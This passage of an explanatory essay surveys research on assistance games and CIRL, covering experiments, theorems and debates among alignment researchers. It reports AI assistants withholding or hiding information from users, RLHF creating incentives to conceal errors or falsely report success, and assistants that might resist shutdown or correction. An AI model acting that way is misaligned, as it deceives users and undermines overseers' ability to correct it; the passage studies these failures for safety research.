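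The paper proves that one such round gives the best possible pair of policies under three conditions. Each goal must have its own signal, an action that would not be the human's best choice under any other goal. The human and robot must do as well with signalling as they would if the robot had known the goal from the start. The human must be perfectly rational, or so close to it that mistakes don't matter. Under these conditions, the robot can find its policy about as quickly as if it knew the goal.

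These conditions are restrictive. The human needs at least as many available actions as there are goals, which rules out the Minecraft game, where there are about 20,000 actions and 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Human error also makes actions less informative. If people who want the wide shape put a block at the side only 71% of the time, and people who want the tall one do so 39% of the time, seeing a block there raises the robot's belief in the wide shape from 20% to only 31%, and it builds the wrong shape again.

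The paper also replies to Milli and Dragan's finding that robots which expect to be taught do worse with real people. It argues that such a robot at least responds more strongly to the human's actions, which gives the human more control even when the robot's model is inaccurate. The block example supports this for a nearly rational human, but the experiment had no human participants.

### Does a trained network reason like an assistant?

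These algorithms maintain beliefs that a designer can inspect. Rohin Shah doubts that the most capable AI systems will work this way. He doesn't work on such algorithms, because they need explicit probabilities over a huge space of reward functions, and he expects very capable AI to arrive before good techniques for handling those probabilities. He would be much keener on the approach if capable AI looked likely to come from explicit planning or search.

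His deeper objection concerns deep learning. Training a large network amounts to searching through possible programs for one that does well on the training examples, and that program then computes what the system does. To get the safety that assistance games are meant to provide, the learned program would have to keep track of what people might want and narrow this down by watching them. But designers can select only for behaviour on the training examples, and many different programs behave the same way on those.

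Two assistants might both remove a wall's extra blocks after a person breaks one. One has inferred that the wall should be lower. The other has only learned to break the neighbouring blocks whenever a person breaks one. They would behave identically as long as people broke blocks only to correct mistakes. If someone broke a block to make room for a window, the first might wait to see what they did next, while the second would demolish the wall.

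AssistanceZero has an explicit belief about the blueprint, but this may not answer Shah. When Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training and let the network choose actions directly, it did just as well, building 27.3% of the house. In that mode, the program doesn't calculate expected rewards from its belief. The network may have learned to reason in an equivalent way, but we can't tell from the score.

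Shah adds that anyone who tries to control how the learned program reasons will face the same problems that other alignment researchers already work on. His objection means that training a network in an assistance game doesn't guarantee that it will have the properties the theory predicts, though it doesn't refute the theory itself.

### Language-model assistants

Laidlaw and colleagues end by proposing to train language models in assistance games. The actions would be chat messages, and θ would be a written task description hidden from the assistant. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant trained over whole conversations would have a reason to ask questions. It would also gain less by fooling the user, because the judge would know the real task. For programming, θ could be a set of tests, some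 of them hidden from the user as well.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment structured much like an assistance game, although they don't present it as one. They trained a small language model as the assistant, using reinforcement learning in conversations of up to five exchanges. The simulated user and the judges knew what the user wanted, but the assistant saw only the conversation.

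The researchers varied only the simulated user. One version was a language model told to play a human user, and another was a model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. The researchers then asked 283 people to work on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and choose the better response at each turn. The assistant trained with the role-playing model won 51% of comparisons against the original, untrained assistant, which is no better than chance, while the one trained with the fine-tuned user won 58%.

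The assistant trained with the role-playing user scored 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that user, up from 68.5 before training, but only 72.9 with the fine-tuned user. Suh and colleagues think role-playing models are too cooperative and predictable, so an assistant can learn to do well with them without learning to help people. A larger role-playing model didn't produce a significantly better assistant, but a larger fine-tuned model did. In Minecraft, too, the assistants trained with unrealistically capable builders did worst.

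Work on better simulated users has continued. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains an assistant against a learned user and turns that user's private thoughts and reactions into coaching notes on each response. The assistant sees only the public conversation when it generates its training responses. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains simulated users to assess each of the assistant's responses from their own point of view, and tests these assessments as rewards. Using them this way departs from Laidlaw and colleagues' proposal, which rewards the assistant for completing the hidden task rather than for pleasing the user.

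All of these methods still select a network by its behaviour. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the belief outside the network and uses no training. Its system, REVOIR, plays a "conversational assistance game". A language model lists a few things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. The system then simulates the user's possible answers to a question, estimates how much better it could act after hearing them, and asks only if the improvement is worth the user's time.

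Suppose the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and the system is 70% sure that a user wants non-dairy milk. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7. If asking would reveal the user's preference but reduce the value by 0.1, asking is worth 0.9, so the system should ask. But if the user can correct a wrong choice afterwards, also with a loss of 0.1, acting at once is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, so the system should act without asking.

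In a simulated household, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' hidden preferences about how to prepare meals when it had examples of other users to draw on. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a question-answering test, REVOIR asked for less clarification overall when users could correct its answers, while the other methods asked for more. Ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications when they had more time to think, apparently because they used it to improve their answers rather than to check whether they had understood the question.

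REVOIR partly avoids Shah's objection, because anyone can read its list of hypotheses and see why it asked a question. But a language model still supplies the hypotheses, predicts the user's answers and rates how good each outcome would be, so errors in the prior, human model and reward model come from that language model. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested it only with simulated users.

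Anthropic takes a more direct approach to correction with its Claude models. In a document it uses in training, presented in "Claude's new constitution" (January 2026), Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development, and generally to put oversight first when it conflicts with Claude's other aims. Anthropic's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. In an assistance game, by contrast, the assistant accepts correction because it is uncertain what people want, and it may stop once it feels sure. Anthropic's request still applies when the model is confident, though training a network on such a document shapes its behaviour without guaranteeing how it reasons.

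## What has the framework shown about other ways of learning rewards?

Most AI systems that learn from people aren't designed around assistance games. But researchers have used these games to work out what other methods, such as IRL and RLHF, can't do and where they go wrong. These results hold whether or not anyone builds the ideal assistant, although most of them rely on some of the assumptions behind it.

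### Learning first and acting later

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah and nine co-authors, compares reward learning and assistance as ways for a system to find out what people want and act on it. As Shah explained on the podcast TalkRL, a reward-learning system has two modules. The first estimates the reward function, perhaps as probabilities over several candidates, and the second picks the actions with the highest expected reward under that estimate. An assistant does both jobs in one module, so it can plan around what it expects to learn later.

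Reward learning is equivalent to a two-phase assistance game in which the human communicates only in the first phase and the assistant acts only in the second, when it can't learn anything more. IRL, the robot's best response to a greedy person in the paperclip game, fits this pattern because the person demonstrates a task in one episode and the robot acts in another.

Shah's main example of what the restriction rules out involves a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't answer questions. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. Suppose each is equally likely, the right pie is worth 9 at dinner time and 6 an hour late, and the wrong pie is worth nothing. A robot that has to finish learning before it acts can guess, which is worth 3 on average, or wait for Alice and serve the right pie an hour late, which is worth 6. An assistant can make the crust, which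 is the same for all three pies, ask Alice about the filling when she gets home, and serve the right pie on time, which is worth 9.

An assistant can also tell which questions are worth asking. A module that only estimates rewards might ask Alice when she likes to eat, what colour she would paint her house, and where she would hide if aliens invaded. All of the answers are information about θ, but most will never affect what the robot does. If painting the house the wrong colour would lower Alice's reward by 10 and there is a 0.1% chance that the robot will ever paint it, the answer is worth at most 0.01, so the robot shouldn't interrupt her to ask.

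The third difference is that an assistant can learn from what people do while it is helping them. If it sees Alice collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl. A robot that used IRL would watch her bake the whole pie and help only with the next one.

People often suggested to Shah that a system could alternate between the two modules, for example with ten steps of learning followed by ten of acting. He argues that this doesn't help, because the modules still don't share information. The acting module can't plan to ask about the filling later, and the learning module can't take into account that the robot is unlikely to meet any aliens.

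The comparison is between ideal agents, so it assumes a good prior, a good model of the human and enough computing power to solve a POMDP. It also concerns how a system behaves in use, which Shah distinguishes from how developers train it. Training on human feedback could produce a system that makes the crust and then asks, or one that guesses. So the result gives developers a standard for judging behaviour, but it isn't an argument against learning from feedback.

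### One formula for many kinds of feedback

People reveal what they want in many ways. They demonstrate tasks, compare results, give instructions, push robots away and switch them off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each of these as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody has listed the options. The probability that a person with reward function r chooses option c is

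P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum covers every option c′ that the person could have chosen. The function ψ translates each option into robot behaviour, because a reward function can score what a robot does but not a sentence or the press of a button. A higher β means a more rational person. To interpret a new kind of feedback, a designer has to specify only the options and the translation:

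| What the person does | The options | What the chosen option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better of two robot paths | The two paths | The path they picked |
| Demonstrates a task | Every path they could have shown | The path they showed |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping there for the rest of the task |
| Says "Avoid the rug" | Every instruction they could have given | Any path that avoids the rug |
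| Scolds the robot | Praise or scolding | What they had expected it to do |
| Leaves a room in a certain state | Every state it could be in | Past behaviour that leads to that state |

The first row is the usual model behind RLHF.

Switching a robot off shows how the formula works. Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug to reach its goal and thinks its owner is equally likely to mind or not. Crossing is worth −2 if the owner minds and 1 if they don't, and stopping is worth 0. If β is 1, an owner who minds has an 88% chance of switching the robot off, and one who doesn't mind has a 27% chance. After the owner switches it off, the robot's belief that they mind rises from 50% to 77%. The off-switch game ended at this point, but here the robot can use what it has learned the next time it comes to a rug.

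The options a person didn't choose are also evidence of what they want. A robot that stood still would be obeying the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. Jeon and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the choice between kinds of feedback, which they call the meta-choice. If the owner could have pushed the robot onto a path around the rug but switched it off instead, perhaps they didn't want it to reach the goal at all.

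A robot can also use the formula to decide what kind of feedback to ask for. In the paper's simulations, demonstrations were most informative when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for refining its estimate.

All of this depends on the human model. The formula assumes that people are noisily rational and that the robot knows which options they considered. If the owner switched the robot off because the phone rang, the robot would learn something false about the rug. The formula also scores each option only by the behaviour it stands for, not by what it might teach the robot, so a robot using it would misread the human in the 2016 experiment who took a worse path in order to teach. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with the wrong human model might infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

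### Side effects as an unfinished instruction

The game can also define a problem that researchers had described only informally. A robot rewarded for crossing a room may break furniture because its reward function doesn't account for furniture. Researchers had proposed several penalties for such side effects but hadn't agreed on exactly what the penalties should achieve. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) defines the problem as an assistance game in which the human reveals the true reward function only after the robot has started work.

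Until then, the best policy balances the reward the robot can expect now against how well it could do later, averaged over everything the human might turn out to want. If the human has the same probability p of revealing the reward function at each step, the robot can treat each state s as though it were worth

(1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V*(s)].

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V*(s) is the most the robot could earn from s once it knew the reward function. Both are averages over the possible reward functions. The robot also has to discount the future more steeply, by (1 − p)γ instead of γ. With these changes the problem becomes an ordinary MDP, which is much easier to solve than a POMDP.

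Suppose a robot can take a shortcut by pushing a crate into a corner, where it will stay stuck. The shortcut earns an average reward of 1 per step, and the longer way earns 0. The robot expects to earn 50 later if the crate can still move, but only 30 if it can't. It gives later reward a weight of p, which is higher the sooner it expects to hear from its designer, and gives the current average reward a weight of 1 − p. With p = 0.1, the longer way scores 0.1 × 50 = 5 and the shortcut scores 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, so the robot leaves the crate alone. With p = 0.01, the longer way scores 0.5 and the shortcut 1.29, so it takes the shortcut. A robot that expects to hear from its designer soon should therefore be more careful to avoid changes it can't undo.

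Turner and colleagues used this idea to test an existing method called attainable utility preservation, which penalises a robot for changing how well it could pursue a set of randomly chosen goals. They compared a robot using this method with an ordinary robot in two small grids. In one grid, the robot could push a crate into a corner, and in the other it could bump into a person. Neither robot knew the true reward function during the first ten steps.

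The researchers scored both robots on 1,000 random reward functions. The penalised robot did better than the ordinary one on 78% of them in the crate grid, but on only 49% in the other grid. It did far better in both grids when the true reward function included a penalty for the side effect, which is the case the method was designed for. When the researchers reversed that reward function, so that the side effect was good and reaching the goal was bad, it did only slightly worse than the ordinary robot.

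The definition still requires a prior over what the human might want, which Turner and colleagues acknowledge is hard to specify. They also assume that the human's message arrives whatever the robot does, but a real robot that valued its future options might try to stop people from correcting it.

### People who are still finding out what they want

In CIRL the human knows θ from the start, but people often have to try things before they know what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who learns this way. In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In the assistive version, the person suggests an option, the robot decides which one to use, and only the person sees the reward.

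If people already know what they want and make only random mistakes, a robot that always uses the option they have suggested most often will lose only a finite amount of reward in total, however long the game lasts. But this robot can fail with someone who is still learning what they like. Suppose tea is always worth 0.5 to a person, and coffee is worth 1 four times out of five and otherwise nothing. They try coffee, get a bad cup and go back to tea. The robot counts their orders, concludes that they prefer tea and keeps serving it, so they lose an average of 0.3 a day and never learn that coffee is usually better.

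Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen with a person who always suggests whatever has been best so far, and that a robot can fix it by occasionally serving every option, less and less often over time. Anyone who most often suggests the option with the best record then learns the true averages, and their most frequent suggestion becomes the right one. When the researchers computed good policies for a robot that knew the person was learning, the robot first explored on the person's behalf, then watched what they chose, and then used what it had learned. A robot that assumed the person already knew what they wanted did not explore first.

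More surprisingly, people who learn badly can be easier to help, because their choices might reveal more about the rewards they see than a better learner's would. Take a person who repeats an option after a good result and switches after a bad one. Playing alone with two options that succeed 90% and 50% of the time, they will choose the worse one a sixth of the time in the long run and succeed about 83% of the time overall. If they instead suggest options to a robot that makes the choices, the robot can infer exactly how the last result turned out, because they suggest the same option again only if the result was good. The robot can therefore play as well as if it saw the rewards itself, and the pair's success rate approaches 90% in the long run.

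The model doesn't require people to know their own preferences, but it does require the robot to know how they learn them. If the robot expected a person to switch after every bad result, but the person stuck with their favourite out of loyalty, the robot would wrongly conclude that the favourite was giving good results.

### Several people with different wishes

When a robot serves several people, they and the robot no longer all share one reward function, so a person may gain by misleading the robot. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches several people and then tries to maximise some combination of their rewards, such as the sum.

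A robot might learn what temperature to set by averaging what two housemates choose. One wants 18 degrees and sets 18. The other wants 22, but setting 22 would make the robot choose 20, so they can get 22 by setting 26. The researchers tested the same strategy on a standard IRL algorithm that pooled two people's paths across a grid. The second person did best by acting honestly when the two had similar preferences, but gained by taking a misleading path when their preferences conflicted.

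A theorem about voting that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 implies that no way of combining demonstrations can fully solve this problem. When demonstrations matter little compared with what the robot does afterwards, any deterministic rule leaves someone without a strategy that is best whatever the others do, unless the rule lets one person decide or allows just two possible outcomes. Gibbard later proved similar limits for rules that use chance.

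However, unlike casting a false vote, faking a demonstration can itself leave a person worse off. Suppose each housemate chooses dinner 12 times. The robot counts each person's most frequent choice as their vote, then uses the votes to choose one final dinner. Each housemate values their favourite dinner at 10 and their second choice at 8. To change their vote, they would have to ask for something else at six or more dinners, losing at least 2 each time. They would lose at least 12 in total, and no final dinner is worth more than 10, so honesty is the best strategy.

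The result depends on the robot acting only briefly. If it went on to cook 1,000 dinners, a person who lied to get a menu worth 8 a night instead of a worthless one would gain 8,000. Developers usually hope that an AI system will act for much longer than people spend teaching it, so Gibbard's limits apply to the more important cases. In a second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) prove that people reveal their preferences honestly in "collegial" games, where they earn a large enough share of the rewards through their own work.

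Honest answers about favourites also don't show how strongly people feel. If two housemates slightly prefer curry and the third is allergic to it, the robot needs to know more than each person's favourite to maximise the sum of their rewards. To compare people, Fickinger and colleagues assume that each person's rewards add up to the same total, but the designer still has to decide how to combine different people's rewards.

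### When an assistant hides information

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study games in which each player may see only part of the world, as in the partially observable off-switch game. They ask whether an assistant that shares the human's goals would ever hide something from the human. They define interference as an action that gives the human less information than another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward.

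They find three reasons for it. The first is that the assistant may know something and have no other way to communicate it. In one example, a user asks for a list of the available versions of some software. The assistant can see which versions will work with the user's other programs, but it can't send a message and can only remove versions from the list. If four are available and only one works, a user who sees the full list and picks at random succeeds a quarter of the time. If the assistant removes the three that don't work, the user always succeeds.

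A user who knows that the assistant removes exactly the versions that won't work learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that there is always a best pair of policies without such interference. They also prove that the assistant never needs to hide anything, even in a single action, if it has no private information or can freely tell the human everything. They doubt that the second condition holds in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

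The second reason is to find out what the human wants. Suppose a user is choosing between two computers with ordinary processors. The assistant will have to choose for the user later, so it wants to know whether they would prefer a computer with a graphics processor. If it makes one of the two look as if it has a graphics processor, the user's choice will reveal their preference. Most people would call this a trick, and it becomes unnecessary if the user adopts a code in which their choice signals their preference, or if the user and the assistant can talk to each other.

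The third reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose one of two settings for a command is worth 0, and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A short summary tells the user which is better, and the full manual also tells them by how much. A noisily rational user with a β of 1 who reads the summary compares 4 with 0 and earns 3.93 on average. With the manual, they compare 1 with 0 half the time, and in those cases often choose the worse setting because the difference is small. Their average falls to 3.86, so the assistant should withhold the manual. This conclusion depends heavily on the model of the human, because a perfectly rational user would earn 4 either way.

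Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing between products when the person and the assistant knew different things about the products. Hiding a product let the assistant steer the person away from it, but also destroyed information that only the person could have used. The assistant's incentive to hide products grew with the amount of information that only it had.

They call this interference rather than deception because it leaves a human who knows the assistant's policy less certain than they could be, but not systematically wrong. Real users rarely know the policy of the system they are using, so for them the difference may not mean much.

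### Do assistance games remove RLHF's incentive to deceive?

RLHF can reward work that only looks good to the people judging it. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to produce such work because they model the assistant and the user as two players with a shared goal that the assistant can't observe.

In an example from Emmons and colleagues, an assistant tries to install software on a remote computer and succeeds half of the time. The computer keeps no log unless the assistant turns logging on. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the user doesn't run it and gets nothing. With a log, the user runs it only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log will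 reveal its failures.

Suppose the assistant learns from people's ratings instead. They give 1 to a log that shows success, 0 to one that shows an error, and 0.7 to a session with no log, because nothing seems to have gone wrong. Turning logging on earns an average rating of 0.5, so training favours leaving it off, which earns 0.7. Emmons and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Lang and co-authors that RLHF can create an incentive to hide error messages when evaluators see only part of what happened. They also cite experiments in which training on human feedback taught language models to mislead people.

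The first assistant is rewarded when the user's experiment works, whatever the user believes, while the second is rewarded for the user's opinion. Emmons and colleagues describe RLHF as one attempt to solve an assistance game, in which the human can only say which of two results they prefer and the system maximises the reward function that best explains those answers. On this view, the problem is that the system treats the answers as though the human had seen everything. A system with a correct human model would treat a good rating for a silent session as weak evidence of success.

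The claim is true of an ideal assistant only if its reward is what the human actually wants and it knows what the human can see. Such an assistant has no incentive to make failed work look successful for its own sake, but it isn't necessarily honest. It may still hide things for the human's benefit, as in the software list, or mislead them to learn their preferences, as with the two computers.

Training such an assistant also requires someone to calculate the true reward, which may be difficult. The judge that Laidlaw and colleagues propose for language models would have access to the user's hidden task but might not be able to check whether the assistant had completed it. If the judge had only the conversation to go on, an assistant that reported a failed installation as a success could receive the full reward, just as it could from a human rater. The guarantees that Ananthakrishnan and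 colleagues proved in 2026 don't cover this case, since the human in their game is the informed player. Replacing RLHF with an assistance game therefore removes the incentive to deceive only to the extent that whoever calculates the reward can check what actually happened.

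## Is it a blueprint for an agent or a statement of the problem?

In the conclusion of their 2016 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present CIRL as a framework for both designing algorithms and analysing incentives, without ranking the two. But their last sentence leans towards design. In response to Wiener's warning, they advise engineers to put no specific purpose into a machine, and instead to build machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along".

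The paper contains no such proof. Its theorems are mostly about the best pair of policies, one for the human and one for the robot, and it concedes that nobody can program a real person to follow the human's policy. A proof would also have to assume that the robot's prior includes the right purpose and that its model of the human is accurate enough to find it. The closest result so far is the 2026 guarantee by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, but their assistant learns which responses earn reward, not what the person wants, and it has to see the rewards to do so. The 2016 sentence is therefore better read as a research goal than as a description of what CIRL achieves.

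### What its proposers wanted it for

Russell wants people to build these machines. Rohin Shah, who summarised *Human Compatible* and a related podcast in October 2019, reports that Russell wrote the book to get the public to understand why AI matters, AI researchers to switch to machines that pursue our objectives, and academics in other fields to help work out how behaviour relates to preferences. Russell also expected commercial pressure to help, since people would pay well for an assistant that knew their preferences.

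The book doesn't present the design as finished. According to Shah's summary, it lists several open problems:

- People act within plans inside larger plans, so a single action says little about what they ultimately want.
- The self that lives through an experience and the self that remembers it may have different preferences.
- Preferences change, and an assistant has to know whether to serve the present ones or the later ones.
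- An assistant loyal to one person may harm others. If Harriet is late for a meeting with Ivan, hers might arrange for Ivan to be even later.

Russell has kept working on the design and co-authored the work on both the Minecraft experiments and the 2026 guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues cite his argument that assistance games could be the core of a solution to controlling superintelligent AI.

Hadfield-Menell, by contrast, told Filan in June 2021 that assistance games are "first and foremost" an analytical tool. He did not think that building one with the technology of the time would by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk. A system powerful enough to be dangerous would need to track more kinds of uncertainty than existing methods of inference could handle. For such systems, he said, researchers can use the theory to identify likely failures and properties to aim for, but it doesn't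 provide instructions for building them.

He did expect short-term benefits. A social media company can measure how much people engage with a post but not how much they later regret it, so its system optimizes for engagement. Work on assistance games might let the company give its system richer goals and adjust them as it learned more.

AssistanceZero has since weakened one of Hadfield-Menell's reasons. It kept useful beliefs about an enormous number of possible houses, though only when it had real blueprints to learn from.

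Alex Flint, a researcher who attended the annual workshop of Russell's centre, gave a third account in 2020. Flint described an assistance game as any arrangement in which the machine has to find out what the person wants and then do it. The person might comment on the machine's work, or the machine might ask questions or simply watch. The researcher's job is to find arrangements that work well. The usual approach to AI is then a special case, in which the person gives the machine a complete objective at the start.

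On this account, CIRL is one way to handle one kind of assistance game, and Flint thought people often mistook it for the centre's whole agenda. Shah, then at the centre, broadly agreed. He valued CIRL because it formalises assistance over a series of decisions. He regarded the algorithm and the results about teaching as examples of what the formalism can do, and said they did not address the core of AI alignment. He believed most of his colleagues held a similar view.

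### A problem stated in mathematics

Around 2022 Shah compared assistance games to coherent extrapolated volition, an idea that Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Roughly, the idea is that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. Many people might accept this goal, but the proposal doesn't include a way to work out what those wishes would be or to make a machine act on them.

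Shah called coherent extrapolated volition English poetry about what we want, and assistance games "math poetry about what we want". He thinks an ideal assistant would do many of the good things people hope for from a corrigible system. The formula for the best policy is exact, but getting this behavior from it requires exactly the right set of possible rewards and exactly the right human model, and nobody knows how to specify either.

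Paul Christiano made a related suggestion in his 2022 exchange with Vendrov. He guessed that Yudkowsky or Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, might object that CIRL only restates the problem and so should be compared with other problem statements rather than with other solutions, but he wasn't sure that either of them held this view. He added that such a restatement could still be a reasonable way to explain the problem to AI researchers without talking about robots killing people.

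Vendrov agreed that CIRL seems right as a formalisation of the problem. When talking to AI researchers, he had found it very helpful to point to a precise mathematical object instead of clusters of blog posts defining words such as "alignment" and "corrigibility".

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that he and his colleagues wrote "The Off-Switch Game" partly to persuade researchers who doubted that a machine would ever have a reason to resist being switched off. He said it had "not really" worked, because the people they were arguing with had moved on to other concerns. But he also said that the subject had become less taboo among AI researchers, arguably in part because of papers like this one. The effect of the mathematics is hard to separate from that of Russell's reputation and public talks.

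Precision also makes it possible to prove a statement wrong. "An assistant that is unsure what people want will let them switch it off" sounds plausible in English. Once it was stated as a theorem about a game, Carey could show exactly when it fails by changing the prior, and Garber and colleagues could do so by changing what each player sees. Nobody can do the same for coherent extrapolated volition, because its terms are too vague to allow a counterexample.

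CIRL also leaves room for different solutions, as a problem statement should. Christiano noted that a CIRL system doesn't have to represent its uncertainty about rewards explicitly. AssistanceZero has an explicit belief about the blueprint, whereas the assistant of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues needs no belief about θ. The two designs have little in common, but the same game defines success for both.

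### The case for building it

Shah would be keen to build such assistants if he expected very capable AI to come from explicit planning rather than deep learning. He thought most of the usual objections to CIRL were "pretty bad".

In a discussion with critics, he also estimated a 50% chance that a serious attempt to build such assistants would fail because of fully updated deference. He considered those odds good, and wrote that if there were no other objections, it would be blindingly obvious that people should pursue the approach.

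Russell disputes the premise about deep learning. In the exchange that Alexander published in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, Russell pointed out that AlphaZero still relies on an old-fashioned search through a tree of moves. Future systems might also combine learned and hand-programmed parts. Yudkowsky accepted that such programs can pursue simple goals in artificial worlds whose rules the programmers know. But he said nobody knows how to make one pursue a real object, such as a paperclip, rather than a webcam image of it.

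AssistanceZero, which extends AlphaZero, supports both readings. It shows that a hybrid of this kind can play a large assistance game, but in a world of blocks where the computer can compare every block with the target structure. Laidlaw and colleagues say that others had largely dismissed assistance games for complex tasks, because planning under so much uncertainty and modelling people accurately both seemed insurmountable. They made real progress on both problems, but neither has a general solution, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* still describes optimal play as generally intractable outside the special class it solves.

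Alex Turner (2019), in *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, raised a different worry, that the design needs one component after another to be "right enough". If a design has five parts, each with an independent 90% chance of being good enough, all five will be good enough only 59% of the time. With ten parts, the figure is 35%.

Turner thought the problem of finding the human was easy to overlook. An assistant that learns about the world forms its own concepts, and its designers have to identify "this person" among them before they know what the concepts will be. If they pick out something slightly different, the assistant will work out the preferences of that thing instead of the person's. Better predictions won't necessarily correct this, because an assistant can predict the world very well and still serve the wrong thing.

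Turner preferred Christiano's idea of approval-directed agents. Such an agent, Arthur, predicts how highly a person, Hugh, would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Turner expected errors in these predictions to make Arthur less useful but not to turn it against Hugh. A commenter replied that it wasn't obvious that this was much more robust, since the designer still has to specify what it means for Hugh to think at length and needs an initial model of Hugh.

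Turner still saw some value in the framework. In the review, Turner calls Russell's book a key tool for outreach, and three years later Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli used an assistance game to define the problem of side effects. They could then test a method against that definition even though the method did not involve inferring rewards.

Shah, who now works on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, has also shifted his emphasis. In 2019 he thought people might be able to correct errors in the human model as they came up, because an assistant unsure of the reward would let them shut it down, though he wasn't sure this would be enough. By 2022 he accepted that an assistant might refuse to be shut down, and he listed narrow safety margins as a point against the approach.

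### Does the restatement make any progress?

Richard Ngo doubts that even the framing helps much. In 2022 he wrote that Russell's proposal almost entirely fails to address the core problems he expects on realistic paths to very capable AI. He argued that a designer who could specify a learning rule that ends at a desirable goal would already have solved the problem of specifying one, and that the assistant's uncertainty along the way is a distraction. He called the proposal a "wrong-way reduction", meaning that it replaces a problem with one that is no easier. Ngo had included CIRL in a course on alignment, partly out of deference to academic opinion, but then decided to remove it.

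Another participant in a discussion of Ngo's view wrote that 99% of the problem lies in the rule for updating beliefs about what people value. This critic said CIRL moves the difficulty into that one small component, which everyone then seems to ignore.

What an assistant infers about a person's preferences depends heavily on how it assumes those preferences affect behaviour. Suppose an assistant thinks a person is equally likely to prefer coffee or tea, then sees them drink coffee on seven mornings and tea on the other three. If it assumes that people have their favourite drink on nine mornings in ten, the odds are 6,561 to 1 that the person prefers coffee. But if the coffee machine is next to the person's desk and the kettle is two floors down, the assistant might instead assume that tea lovers drink coffee on 70% of mornings and coffee lovers on 95%. The odds are then about 25 to 1 that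 the person prefers tea.

Both assistants start with the same prior and use Bayes' rule correctly, and both will become more certain if the person keeps acting the same way. CIRL specifies how an assistant should use its model of the human, but the assistant's conclusion here depends entirely on which model it has.

Russell answers this kind of criticism with an analogy. If someone asks for the square root of a trillion-digit number, writing down an algorithm for square roots and proving it correct does more than move the problem up a level. Otherwise, he argues, computer science has never made any progress. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than a full description of those preferences, so looking for the rule is some progress. But he doesn't think anyone knows such a rule, or that it has to be simple enough for people to write in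 twenty lines of code.

The analogy also shows what CIRL lacks. An old method for finding the square root of 2 is to take any positive guess, divide 2 by it, and average the result with the guess. Repeating this from a guess of 1 gives 1.5, then about 1.4167, then about 1.4142. The method approaches the right answer from any positive guess, and anyone can check the result by squaring it. In CIRL, by contrast, the assistant's conclusion depends on its prior and its model of the human, and there is no comparable way to check whether it has found what the person wants.

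Shah compared CIRL with the rocket equation. He argued that someone who wanted to go to the Moon should be excited to discover this equation, even though 99% of the work would remain. Ngo replied that the equation accounts for well over 5% of the conceptual work of reaching the Moon, but he put CIRL's share of the conceptual work on alignment below 5%, and most likely below 1%.

These percentages are only impressions, because nobody can measure conceptual work. The two differ more clearly in whether their inputs can be measured. Engineers use the rocket equation to work out how much of a rocket's mass must be fuel from its exhaust speed and the change in speed they need, both of which they can measure or calculate. The off-switch game has similar formulas, such as the condition that an assistant should wait if |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). But β measures how noisy the human's judgement is, and nobody knows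 how to measure that for a person judging the plans of a much more capable machine.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to a more basic assumption than the update rule: that a person has a utility function at all. The assistant in an assistance game takes this for granted and is uncertain only about which function it is. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can rank them. If Berlin was right, there is no true θ for the assistant to find, even if it considers every possible value of θ.

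Flint had asked a similar question about a rainforest. Its plants and animals compete, so it has no single set of aims, yet people can clearly protect it or damage it. Shah replied that helping a rainforest makes sense only if one can treat it as trying to do something, though he allowed that a reward function might be a poor way to describe what it is trying to do. He thought CIRL's assumption that the reward function is fixed was a bigger flaw, because people change.

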